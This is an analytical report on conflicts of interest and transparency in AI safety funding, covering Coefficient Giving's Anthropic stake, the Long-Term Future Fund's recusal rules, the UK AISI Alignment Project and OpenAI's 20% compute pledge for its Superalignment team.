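The couple also have social and professional ties to Anthropic. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president, and Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic had hired him. He led the latest revision of its main safety policy, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*. A March 2026 copy of the funder's Wikipedia entry, *Coefficient Giving*, still lists him as one of the funder's leaders, alongside Moskovitz, Tuna and Berger, but may be out of date.

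Giving up the shares is good evidence that the couple are not funding safety research to enrich themselves, though it would be stronger if they had not already promised to give away most of their fortune by signing the Giving Pledge. The money available for grants is still linked to Anthropic's success.

Suppose the nonprofit holds $5 billion of Anthropic stock and gives away 10% of its assets each year. If new safety rules halved Anthropic's value, the couple's personal wealth would not change, but the nonprofit's annual giving would fall from $500 million to $250 million. A grantmaker who believed in the nonprofit's work could be reluctant to fund a campaign for such rules, even with no thought of personal gain. Because the couple have not named the nonprofit, outsiders cannot tell whether any of its money will go to AI safety, who votes its shares or when it plans to sell them.

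A funder that expects AI to cause a catastrophe should be willing to lose half its budget to prevent one. Selling the Anthropic shares on a fixed schedule and diversifying would remove most of the temptation, but it would also mean giving up some influence over the company.

### Money from AI companies' employees

Future donations may be a bigger temptation than the existing stake. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Anthropic is also setting up its own charitable fund. Many employees want to donate too, but most cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027.

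Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimates that AI wealth could add at least $37 billion a year to American philanthropy. Berger told Smith that $40 billion would be four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends each year. Smith expects Coefficient Giving and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new money, and describes Coefficient Giving as a favorite of Anthropic's executives.

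The sums change quickly. The founders' pledge was worth about $38 billion when Transformer wrote about it in early 2026. In Nolan's (2026) *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, the company's value reaches about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, then falls toward $1 trillion within nine days. At $1 trillion, the pledge would be worth about $75 billion instead of $112 billion. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on how investors value AI companies. If their shares crashed, the groups that check their safety could lose funding just as the companies came under more pressure to cut corners.

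Nonprofits have lost expected funding before. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, charities that had counted on grants from its founder's Future Fund never received them. Jeff Kaufman, a researcher at a biosecurity nonprofit, told Transformer that Anthropic's employees earned their shares legitimately, so charities should not have to return the money even if the industry collapses. But a charity that has hired staff expecting another grant could still lose that grant.

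Donors who work at AI companies can influence an agenda without giving instructions. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters and demanded a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI without human help. A grant to the organizers probably wouldn't move the share price much, but it might annoy employees who were about to choose where to donate. A fundraiser would notice that risk even if the funder owned no Anthropic stock.

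### The accusation and the reply

Transformer reports that Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has publicly said Coefficient Giving withholds money from her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum expected donors in the industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them", and warned that critics could portray safety groups that take their money as lobbyists for Anthropic's shareholders.

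The conflict of interest also affects groups that check companies' work. Anthropic's safety policy recommends outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations for nonprofits that might do these reviews. METR, an evaluator, refuses money from AI companies and their executives, but others have no published policy on such gifts. The Transformer article also raises a concern about "group think", because many organizations that monitor Anthropic share the outlook of its staff. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.

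Berger has responded to the suspicion by saying, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He told Smith that Coefficient Giving has less of a personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI than the companies do, and that it shares notes with the OpenAI Foundation. Coefficient Giving has conceded that it holds a "concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety, and has asked other donors to "correct our blind spots".

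Elmore's accusation is hard to assess, because a funder could reject a protest group for many reasons, such as doubting that protests work or preferring technical research. Some evidence also counts against it. In its announcement, Resolution warns that AI companies are building a "dangerous object" very fast, and the grant is meant to narrow the gap between their resources and those of independent alignment researchers. Moskovitz's public call for Anthropic to slow down also counts in his favor, although a statement takes much less commitment than a grant.

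But neither would reassure someone who thinks the funder avoids work that could force Anthropic to stop. Resolution's research might help the company if it led to better ways of aligning models. Coefficient Giving could reply more convincingly by publishing how it judges campaigns to pause AI and what evidence would change its mind. Large grants to groups that criticize Anthropic in particular would be more convincing still, because a self-serving funder would be less likely to make them.

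### Recusal in a small field

The Long-Term Future Fund pooled donations to support small, early-stage projects, mostly on AI risk. It belonged to EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds within the effective altruism movement. From 2017 to 2026 it made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000, according to EA Funds. Its managers were part-time and mostly worked in the same small field as the applicants, so they often knew the people applying.

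In 2020 Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, posted a draft conflict-of-interest policy and asked for criticism. *Request for Feedback* sorted conflicts into those a manager would have to disclose to the other managers, those the fund would publish if it made the grant, and those that would require recusal. The table gives the main examples.

| Manager's tie to the applicant | Draft rule |
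|---|---|
| Current partner, partner within the past year, or close relative | Recusal |
| Substantial romantic relationship that ended more than a year ago | Publish, if the manager still votes |
| Housemate | Publish, if the manager still votes |
| Manager's partner or very close friend works for the applicant | Publish, if the manager still votes |
| Close friend, or collaborator on a significant project | Disclose, but no recusal needed |
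| Ordinary friend | No action needed |

The draft was much more lenient than the rules at the National Institutes of Health, which exclude even recent coauthors. It was broader in one respect, because it asked managers to consider past quarrels and rivalries as well as friendships.

Habryka argued against recusal because usually only one or two managers knew enough to judge a project, and they were also the most likely to know the applicant. The whole group could rarely spend more than an hour on a grant, so if the expert withdrew, the others would either reject a good project or take the expert's word for it, making the recusal a formality. He also worried that recusal would punish managers for getting to know promising researchers. He preferred to publish the ties and let donors decide whether they had led to bad grants.

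Commenters raised several objections:

- A manager could withdraw from the vote and still tell the others what they knew. The others would then have to look at the project more carefully, which Habryka wanted anyway.
- Most people cannot judge a housemate or former partner objectively, especially one who badly needs the money.
- Publishing past relationships could embarrass applicants or discourage them from applying.
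- Donors to a public fund rely on disclosure more than Moskovitz and Tuna do, because they cannot ask the staff for private details.

One commenter described a compromise used in the Australian civil service, where staff tell a senior manager about any tie that a reasonable person might find suspicious. The manager decides what to do and keeps a private record. Habryka objected that another layer of oversight would take time and could leave nobody clearly responsible. His concern was reasonable for a group of part-time volunteers, but one person checking conflicts by email would not have needed much time.

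Danielle Li found that reviewers with intellectual ties to applicants bring both expertise and bias. This supports part of Habryka's case, but it does not support letting housemates vote, because Li did not study personal ties.

At first the fund acted on its preference for openness by publishing detailed payout reports. If a conflicted manager's vote had affected a grant decision, the report described the conflict, and sometimes a manager with weaker ties added a separate assessment. Any manager could also veto a grant.

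A later internal policy almost reversed the draft. By default, a manager with a conflict of interest withdrew from the discussion and the vote, but could still answer questions. If nobody else could judge the project, the fund tried to pass it to another funder, and as a last resort it could let the conflicted manager take part. Managers no longer had to publish their conflicts or recusals. The new policy probably protected better against favoritism, but donors could see less of how it was applied. A departing chair wrote in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* that the wider community had "fairly little insight" into how the fund worked. By 2026, the fund had not published a payout report for a long time.

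The fund closed in August 2026. *Closing the LTFF* explains that the fund's managers wanted to do other work and that many of the grants they found most exciting had become legally awkward for the charity that housed the fund. They put about a quarter of the remaining money into a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Most of the rest is going through Lightcone Commons, which Habryka started.

Lightcone waived its 5% in fees "to avoid any perception of conflict of interest". The successor's first grant was about $1 million, a quarter of the money, so the fees on the remaining $3 million or so would have been roughly $150,000. The waiver removed a direct financial benefit, but Habryka's new project still gained reputation and influence by receiving about $3 million to distribute from a fund he had helped to manage. The managers argue that donors had trusted them personally to spend the money,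 so they should keep choosing the grants.

### Bias without money

A funder's agenda might be lopsided even if its staff had no financial or romantic conflicts of interest. One critic, who ran an organization that lobbied for AI regulation, counted about four people with research backgrounds on AI safety grantmaking teams for every one with an advocacy background. The critic also estimated that US AI policy had three researchers for every advocate, and argued that the field needed the opposite ratio. Former researchers may find it easier to judge a research proposal than a plan to win votes in Congress, and they may know more researchers than advocates.

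The same critic looked up the staff of five large funders and found nobody who had made grants at a traditional foundation. None of the five seemed to use written scoring criteria for most AI policy grants. The critic had helped award money for homelessness services, where applicants knew in advance how many points each result was worth, and independent judges scored whatever was hard to measure. A similar system for AI safety could let staff make exceptions, as long as they explained them.

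The critic's organization had depended on these funders, so this was not a neutral assessment. The match between staff and grants also does not prove that one caused the other, since a funder that had already concluded research was more useful would hire researchers to judge it. A fairer test would give the same set of research and advocacy proposals to grantmakers from both backgrounds. If former advocates consistently ranked the advocacy proposals higher than former researchers did, a funder's hiring would influence which kind of work it supported, and rules about personal ties would not prevent that.

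Scoring criteria would help outsiders see what a funder values, but they could make it harder for the funder to support a project it hadn't anticipated when writing the criteria.

### The case for trusting a few people's judgment

Funders' best argument against committees and strict rules is that the most valuable projects often look strange at first. Open Philanthropy calls its approach "hits-based giving", which means accepting many failures for the sake of a few large successes. Berger told Smith that Open Philanthropy's early interest in AI safety seemed "really weird" to other people, and that philanthropy should support causes that have a strong ethical argument but lack majority support from voters or paying customers.

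An example with invented figures shows how a committee could get this wrong. Five reviewers score two projects out of 10. An ordinary project gets 5 from everyone. An unusual one gets 10 from the reviewer who knows the subject and 3 from each of the others, for an average of 4.4, so the committee funds the ordinary project. The ordinary project would certainly produce $1 million in benefits, while the unusual one has a 5% chance of producing $100 million and otherwise produces nothing. The unusual project is therefore worth $5 million on average, five times as much as the one the committee chose.

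The drawback is that favoritism would look much the same from outside. Even if every grant were as good as the unusual project, there would be about a 36% chance (0.95^20) that none of the first 20 succeeded. A funder that had given the money to friends with bad ideas could also point to 20 failures and say it was waiting for a hit.

Successes are weak evidence too if the funder picks which ones to mention. Redwood's work for OpenAI suggests that Coefficient Giving was right to support Redwood early, and Hazell credits the funder with helping to start other influential organizations. Neither example shows how many similar grants failed, or whether an ordinary committee would have rejected the ones that worked.

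The Long-Term Future Fund's 820 grants offer a better test. If each had a 5% chance of success, there should be about 41 hits, enough to look for patterns. Outside researchers could run it in three steps:

1. They would take a random sample of old applications, both funded and rejected, and remove the names and anything written after the decision.
2. A committee of experts with no ties to the fund would score them. If it rejected most of the projects that later succeeded, the argument for individual judgment would be much stronger.
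3. Graders who did not know about the managers' personal ties would rate how the funded projects turned out. The researchers would then use the fund's private records to compare grants that involved a conflict with those that did not.

Habryka's view that closeness brings useful knowledge would be more plausible if grants to people the managers knew did at least as well as the others. If they did clearly worse, recusal would have been worth the lost expertise. The comparison would be imperfect because well-connected grantees may get more help later, and experts may recognize a famous project even without its name. The records would also have to stay confidential, as they did in the Health Effects Institute's reanalysis.

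Nobody has announced a test like this, but the successor fund has promised some openness. It plans to publish quarterly reports explaining a sample of its grants, starting before the end of 2026. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* says that EA Funds has agreed to let the group evaluate the new fund in early 2027. Giving What We Can belongs to the same movement, and Dario Amodei has signed its pledge to donate at least 10% of income, so a skeptic might want a second opinion. The fund will be only a few months old when it is evaluated. Evaluators will be able to check whether it explained its choices and managed its conflicts of interest, but the fund expects most of its grants to fail, so it will need years to show that its judgment was good.

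## The UK's Alignment Project, paid for partly by AI companies

AI companies also fund outside safety researchers. This is a clearer conflict of interest than Coefficient Giving's ties to Anthropic, because the donor makes the systems that the researchers study. One remedy is to have someone else distribute the money, as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does through the Alignment Project, a fund whose backers include Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. There is fairly good evidence that OpenAI did not choose who received grants, but much less evidence that the companies had no influence on the research topics.

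### Who pays

The fund opened in July 2025 with about £15 million. Six more funders had joined by February 2026, which brought the total to more than £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

| Type of funder | From the launch | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic | Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Public bodies | UK AISI, Canadian AI Safety Institute, UK Research and Innovation, ARIA | Australia's AI Safety Institute |
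| Philanthropies, investors and research organizations | CIFAR, Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy |

OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the total. The announcement gives no figures for the other companies, so readers cannot work out how much of the fund comes from companies. By contrast, the Health Effects Institute publishes how much it gets from its regulator and how much from industry.

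That institute was credible because its two sides wanted different answers. The British government's interests are closer to those of the AI companies. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* quotes the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying "We can only unlock the full power of AI if people trust it". A government that wants people to use AI has good reason to fund research that makes it safer, but less reason to fund research that might conclude that a popular product should be withdrawn.

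### From 800 applications to 60 grants

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) set out the rules for the first round, which went like this:

1. Researchers sent in short proposals by September 10, 2025. UK AISI received more than 800, from 466 institutions in 42 countries.
2. Staff checked that the applicants were eligible. UK AISI's "Research Sponsors", who are experts in the field, then judged each proposal on its relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and team. This produced a shortlist of 101.
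3. Each shortlisted team spent three or four weeks improving its proposal with help from a Research Sponsor.
4. Expert reviewers assessed the full proposals. Research Sponsors could not serve on this panel.
5. A board made the final decisions, and in February 2026 UK AISI announced 60 grants. Most grants in the program were supposed to be between £50,000 and £1 million.

Keeping the sponsors off the final panel was sensible, because someone who has spent weeks improving a proposal will probably want it to win. But the sponsors were the judges at the earlier shortlisting stage, where about 700 of the roughly 740 unsuccessful proposals failed. If UK AISI kept to the published timetable, the sponsors had about five working days to assess 800 proposals. A skeptic who wonders which approaches were seriously considered should therefore ask about the sponsors first.

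### Did the companies pick the winners?

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's grant pays for more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted. It says the money does not set up a separate way of choosing projects, "nor influence the existing process".

The dates support this. Full proposals were due on October 15, 2025, and UK AISI planned to tell applicants the results by November 19. OpenAI announced its grant about three months later. The 60 projects received an average of about £450,000, so the original £15 million would have covered about 33 of them, and OpenAI's money about 12 more. If UK AISI went further down a ranking it already had, OpenAI had no opportunity to choose projects. UK AISI could prove this by publishing the ranking as it stood before OpenAI joined, without the names of rejected applicants.

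However, the guidance also says that each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". OpenAI's statement does not rule this out, because the existing process already allowed it. The dates do not rule it out for Anthropic and Amazon Web Services either, because both were funders from the start.

There is no evidence that either company scored any proposals, and the rule has an innocent explanation. Some backers are investors, who could offer for-profit applicants money for a stake in the business and would want to judge the business first. UK AISI could settle the question by saying which funders scored proposals and whether their scores changed any decisions.

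The rules on conflicts of interest also lack detail. The guidance for applicants states that conflicts "will be considered" from the shortlisting stage onward, but it doesn't define a conflict or explain what happens to a reviewer who has one. By contrast, the National Institutes of Health publishes a detailed list of ties that require a reviewer to leave the room.

One of the 60 grants went to LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the Alignment Project's advisers. LawZero's plan to build AI that is less likely to deceive people clearly fits the fund's purpose, and Bengio may have had nothing to do with the grant. But an outsider has to assume that UK AISI kept him out of the decision.

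UK AISI published the list of winners and described three of the projects in some detail. Applicants who were not shortlisted received no individual feedback, so they know less about why they were rejected than applicants to the American or Swiss funders do.

### Who chose the topics?

UK AISI's own staff wrote the list of research topics, which covers fields from mathematics to economics. The economics part, *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory* (2025), appeared online under Cecilia Wood's name. Another part, *Computational Complexity Theory*, proposes research on mathematical guarantees for methods in which people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones.

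When UK AISI posted the list in 2025, it acknowledged that some topics had more detail because its own teams "or our collaborators" had worked on them. Many of the alignment questions were about supervising more capable systems, including through debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. UK AISI also said it had deliberately chosen areas it thought other safety researchers underrated.

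This candid account suggests that the staff's existing interests shaped the agenda more than any company did. UK AISI also accepted proposals on subjects not on the list, including governance. For more ideas, it pointed applicants to lists by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

Companies could still have influenced the topics in less direct ways. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* advertises that the institute has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that its staff get "priority access to top models". Former employees may bring the companies' view of which problems matter. An institute that needs access to a company's models also has a reason not to annoy that company.

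The project has seven advisers, who according to UK AISI "will guide the direction and research focus". Five are university professors, including Bengio and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University. The other two are Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, and Sydney Levine, a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind whose place was still marked as unconfirmed. Kolter joined OpenAI's board of directors in 2024, but the project's website gives only his university post. His knowledge of OpenAI may make him a better adviser, and nothing suggests that he favored the company, but the website could easily have disclosed the tie.

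A company's most important influence may be its decision to fund the project at all. OpenAI could read the topic list for months before it joined. A company that waits for an independent agenda it likes and then funds more of it gets much of the benefit of writing the agenda itself. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe the same effect when companies fund sincere scientists whose work already suits them.

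OpenAI said in its announcement that companies are well placed to do research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing power, while outsiders can explore "conceptual, theoretical, and blue-sky ideas". That division of labor is reasonable, since theoretical work doesn't usually need much computing power. But it also leaves the companies to do most of the research on their own newest models, which is the research most likely to produce findings that embarrass them.

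In OpenAI's favor, it also argues in the announcement for research that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working. A company that only wanted good publicity for its own methods would have little reason to pay for that. On the other hand, $7.5 million is a small price for good publicity, at 3% of what the OpenAI Foundation is giving to AI safety in 2026.

UK AISI published the topics about six months before OpenAI's grant, which supports the claim that OpenAI did not write them. The public evidence does not rule out that the companies influenced them, however. Anthropic was already a funder when the list came out, and OpenAI's assurance covers only the selection process. The fund's scope also suits AI companies fairly well. The fund pays for ways to reduce the risks from misaligned AI, so a study of how chatbots affect teenagers, or of whether companies should slow down, would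 have been harder to fit in.

### The results and the missing second round

The Health Effects Institute publishes every result, but the Alignment Project did not promise to do so. UK AISI told applicants that any limits on publication would depend on the project and its funder, and that they should check with the funder before releasing results. Some limits are reasonable, such as withholding a method for attacking AI systems from people who might use it. But if a company paid for a study of its own model, the same rule could let it delay unfavorable results.

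Researchers keep the rights to their inventions, but they must give the Alignment Project a free worldwide license that it can pass on to others. A company in the coalition might therefore be able to use the results in its products and gain commercially from the fund without influencing any grants. This would not be improper, since the point of alignment research is for AI companies to use it.

The second round never opened. In February 2026 UK AISI said it would take applications that summer, and its *Our priority research areas* repeated the plan. By August UK AISI had said on the project's website that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason.

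The explanation may be innocent. Staff who had just handled 800 applications might have been too busy supervising 60 projects, or UK AISI might have found a better use for its money. But funders might also have declined to pay again, perhaps because they disliked some of the grants. A short public explanation would have helped. A fund that depends on voluntary gifts has to keep its donors happy to run another round, even if they have no say in the current one.

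### Other ways to spend company money

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in 2023 with help from philanthropists. It belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) notes that an outside organization, Meridian Institute, ran the fund independently at first. But the companies had announced at the launch that the fund would focus mainly on better ways of testing advanced models. Even if Meridian chose every grantee impartially, the money could still have gone to a research topic the companies had picked.

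In 2026 Google DeepMind and Schmidt Sciences, one of the Alignment Project's backers, supported a call for research on multi-agent safety, which deals with the risks of many AI systems interacting. A philanthropic partner adds little credibility to company funding unless it can reject the company's preferred topics.

Some companies keep control of the grants they fund. In August 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that lets people download and modify its models, offered researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, its service for training models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) lists topics the company finds promising but allows others. Researchers can spend the credits only on the company's own product, so the grants cost the company less than their face value and may attract future customers. But the listed topics include how much harm someone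 could do with a downloadable model after removing its safeguards, and a finding that the harm could be serious would count against the company's whole approach.

Anthropic proposed a far larger fund, the Public Benefit Fund, in *Investing in the public benefit* (October 2026). If stockholders approved, Anthropic would put 5% of its stock into a wholly owned subsidiary. At a valuation of $1 trillion, that stake would be worth $50 billion, more than a thousand times the size of the Alignment Project. Anthropic's board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose by half above a set baseline.

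Anthropic suggests that the new fund, which is not mainly for safety research, could make large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to groups such as workers who lose out because of AI. It plans to keep its safety research inside the main company, because such work has "both a public benefit component and for-profit value". Ellen made a similar point as a criticism, arguing that safety techniques also help companies build products.

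EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not said who would oversee the fund, who would receive the money or what the baseline was, but had promised more details in the coming months. The fund is a type of company that has to disclose less than a charitable foundation. Anthropic says it chose this structure for flexibility, and that the fund will not use its shares for lobbying or political donations.

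Months before the announcement, Fortune (2026) quoted DeVaan, a critic of Anthropic's giving who studies donations by the very rich. She argued that companies cannot be responsible for "their own definition of what their altruistic mandate is" and that the public should decide. If the fund ever paid for safety research, applicants would also have a reason to avoid work that could lower Anthropic's share price, as they do with philanthropic donors who hold Anthropic stock.

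The table compares who controls each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Topics | Selection | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | UK AISI's staff, with outside advisers | UK AISI's reviewers and board, though funders may add their own scores | UK AISI and its funders |
| AI Safety Fund | The companies set the initial focus | Meridian Institute at first | The companies and philanthropic donors |
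| Thinking Machines' credits | The company, which also welcomes other ideas | The company | The company |
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Anthropic | Anthropic, which has not said who will decide | Anthropic's board decides whether to add shares |

Of the four, the Alignment Project has the most independence in choosing topics, and it is the only one in which a government runs the selection. None of the four protects the renewal of its funding, so the people who pay can stop if they dislike the results.

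### A pooled fund for independent assessments

Koivula and Tlaie propose a way to make the payments more predictable for the outside groups that test AI models for danger. Many of these groups are small and could come to depend on the companies they assess. Koivula and Tlaie compare this risk to the case of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while it was supposed to be checking the company's accounts.

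Under their plan, AI companies would pay into a shared fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of what it invests in general-purpose AI, so a company that invested $20 billion would pay $10 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. Assessors would have to move on from a company after a set period, and they could use a protected channel to report attempts to interfere.

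The formula is the best part of the plan because a company that received a harsh assessment could not quietly give less the following year when everyone knew what it owed. It could still leave the fund unless the law required it to pay. Nearly all the money would come from AI companies, so the funders would share an interest in gentle assessments, just as the cigarette makers shared an interest in research that avoided the subject of smoking. The proposal also allows for philanthropic donations, but they would have to be large to balance the companies' contributions.

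The fund would also keep a list of approved testing methods, which industry would help develop. Some such list is necessary to keep out incompetent assessors, but whoever controls it decides what assessors can look for. If the list covered only cyberattacks and biological weapons, a completely independent assessor could still never test whether a chatbot encourages suicidal users to harm themselves.

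## OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its computing power

A pledge to contribute a share of resources can bind a company only if everyone agrees on how to calculate the share. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people, but did not explain how it would calculate the 20%. Ten months later it broke up the team that led this research, and people familiar with the team's work said the team had never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI insisted that it was keeping its promise, but outsiders could not check.

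### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. "Compute" is computing power, which comes mainly from specialized chips called GPUs. OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment under Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team hoped to solve the main technical problems within four years by building an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then running it on a huge scale.

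The promise was easy to misread. "Secured to date" seems to limit it to the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, but the South China Morning Post described it as a fifth of the power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include chips it bought later. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to one person familiar with the team's work, OpenAI never told the team whether to expect 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the rest in the fourth.

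Suppose a company's chips can do 100 units of work a year when it makes the promise, and its computing power then triples every year. Over the four years, it would have 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units, or 4,000 in total. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on computing power has roughly tripled each year.

| Reading of the promise | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of the 4,000 units |
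|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the original amount each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
| The same total, mostly in the last year | 1 | 1 | 1 | 17 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20% of the original amount each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2% |
| 20% of whatever the company has that year | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 | 20% |

The most generous reading of the pledge provides 40 times as much computing power as the least generous. Even 20 units a year, a fifth of the company's computing power at the start, is only 0.7% of its computing power by the fourth year. The word "secured" is also ambiguous, because it could include chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

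Promising a fixed amount was reasonable, since OpenAI could not know how fast it would grow. But readers who remembered only "20%" gave the company credit for a much bigger promise.

### The team's breakup

Sutskever was also on OpenAI's board, and in November 2023 he voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman returned after the staff rebelled, and Sutskever never went back to work. In May 2024 he and Leike left the company within days of each other. OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members of the team that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that the company said it was redistributing the work.

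Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He ended by telling OpenAI's employees that he was counting on them to change the company's culture (Goldman, 2024).

Kahn spoke to about half a dozen people who knew the team's work. They said the team got its computing power from an ordinary budget that OpenAI reviewed every quarter, and that its share never came close to 20%. Researchers could also ask for extra capacity between reviews, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned the team down. The team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Most sources said the problem got worse after the attempt to fire Altman, though one said it had been there from the start.

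The sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI. Some may also have resented the company, and research teams usually want more chips than they get. But others made similar complaints under their own names. William Saunders (2024), who had worked on the team, told a Senate hearing that its leaders and many of its most important members quit because they had struggled to get enough resources. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former researcher, estimated in Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) that the number of staff working on the safety of highly capable future AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. The team therefore very likely got far less than a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 computing power.

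OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. In a public reply to Leike, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked him and called for "a very tight feedback loop" and "rigorous testing". Kahn took this to mean much more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. This agenda is defensible, because researchers can learn a lot from real models, but it also suits a company that has to test its products before selling them.

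### What OpenAI said it had meant

In July 2024 five senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honor its commitment to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to AI safety research and, if not, what percentage it was dedicating (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024).

OpenAI replied that it had promised at least 20% of the computing resources it had secured, over a multi-year period, and was still keeping that promise. It said the promise had always applied to safety work across the company, not to one team. It did not say how much of that computing power it had used so far. Altman posted a similar statement on X, quoted by NDTV, but left out that the promise covered only computing power OpenAI had already secured.

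OpenAI had a point about the team, since its 2023 announcement said it expected "many teams to contribute", even though it called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet". However, the 20% was for aligning superintelligence, and the announcement said the new team's work was in addition to existing safety work on models like ChatGPT. By 2024, OpenAI described the purpose of the 20% as AI safety in general, which let it count the existing work too. A medical researcher who broadened a trial's registered outcome like this would have to declare the change.

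OpenAI may not have broken the literal promise, because the four years run until July 2027 and nothing required a minimum amount each year. It could still deliver most of the computing power in the last few months. The promise is therefore poor evidence of good intentions, since a company that did not care about safety could have made it without much risk of anyone proving it had been broken.

### OpenAI's safety teams in 2026

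OpenAI has reorganized its safety work several times since then. In February 2026 it disbanded Mission Alignment, a successor to Superalignment, after 16 months. In July it put all its safety teams under Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* quotes the chief research officer, Mark Chen, saying safety should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics think a safety team that reports to a research leader will find it harder to block a product.

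In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), nobody disputes that OpenAI had divided the work by subject among senior staff.

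Putting safety researchers next to the engineers who build the models could well make their advice more useful, but it also makes their work harder for outsiders to measure. Kokotajlo could count the people who had left a group of safety researchers in 2024, whereas someone who now splits their time between safety and making a model more capable could be counted as working on either.

OpenAI's *Research and releases* lists the company's recent safety and alignment work, including ways of detecting misaligned models, research on whether a model's written reasoning helps people oversee it, and guidelines for safety cases (structured arguments that an activity is safe). OpenAI has also published a framework for reporting misaligned behavior, along with six reports. Much of this work concerns current models or the next ones, as Altman and Brockman had suggested in 2024. An outsider can judge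 the quality of each publication but can't tell from the list what share of the company's resources went into them.

### What counts as safety research

In August 2026, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring had increased its use of computing power by about 20% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). It had also paused some frontier training. OpenAI gave up far more by taking these steps than by making a promise, so they are better evidence that it will make sacrifices for safety. It is less clear that they count toward the pledge, because monitoring today's systems fits OpenAI's 2024 description, "safety efforts across the entire company", much better than the original goal of aligning superintelligence. And if monitoring adds 20 units of computing power to every 100, it takes up about 17% of the new total (20 / 120), which is less than a fifth.

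Training models to follow instructions is even harder to classify. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI named reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to do this, as one of its "current techniques for aligning AI", but a company that cared only about its product would use it too.

Suppose that in one quarter a company uses 1,000 units of computing power for research and 1,000 for serving customers. Of the research units, 40 go to studying deception and hidden goals in models, 30 to monitoring AI agents, and 150 to training models to follow instructions.

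| What the company counts as safety | Units | Share of research | Share of all computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only deception and hidden goals | 40 | 4% | 2% |
| Monitoring as well | 70 | 7% | 3.5% |
| Monitoring and instruction training as well | 220 | 22% | 11% |

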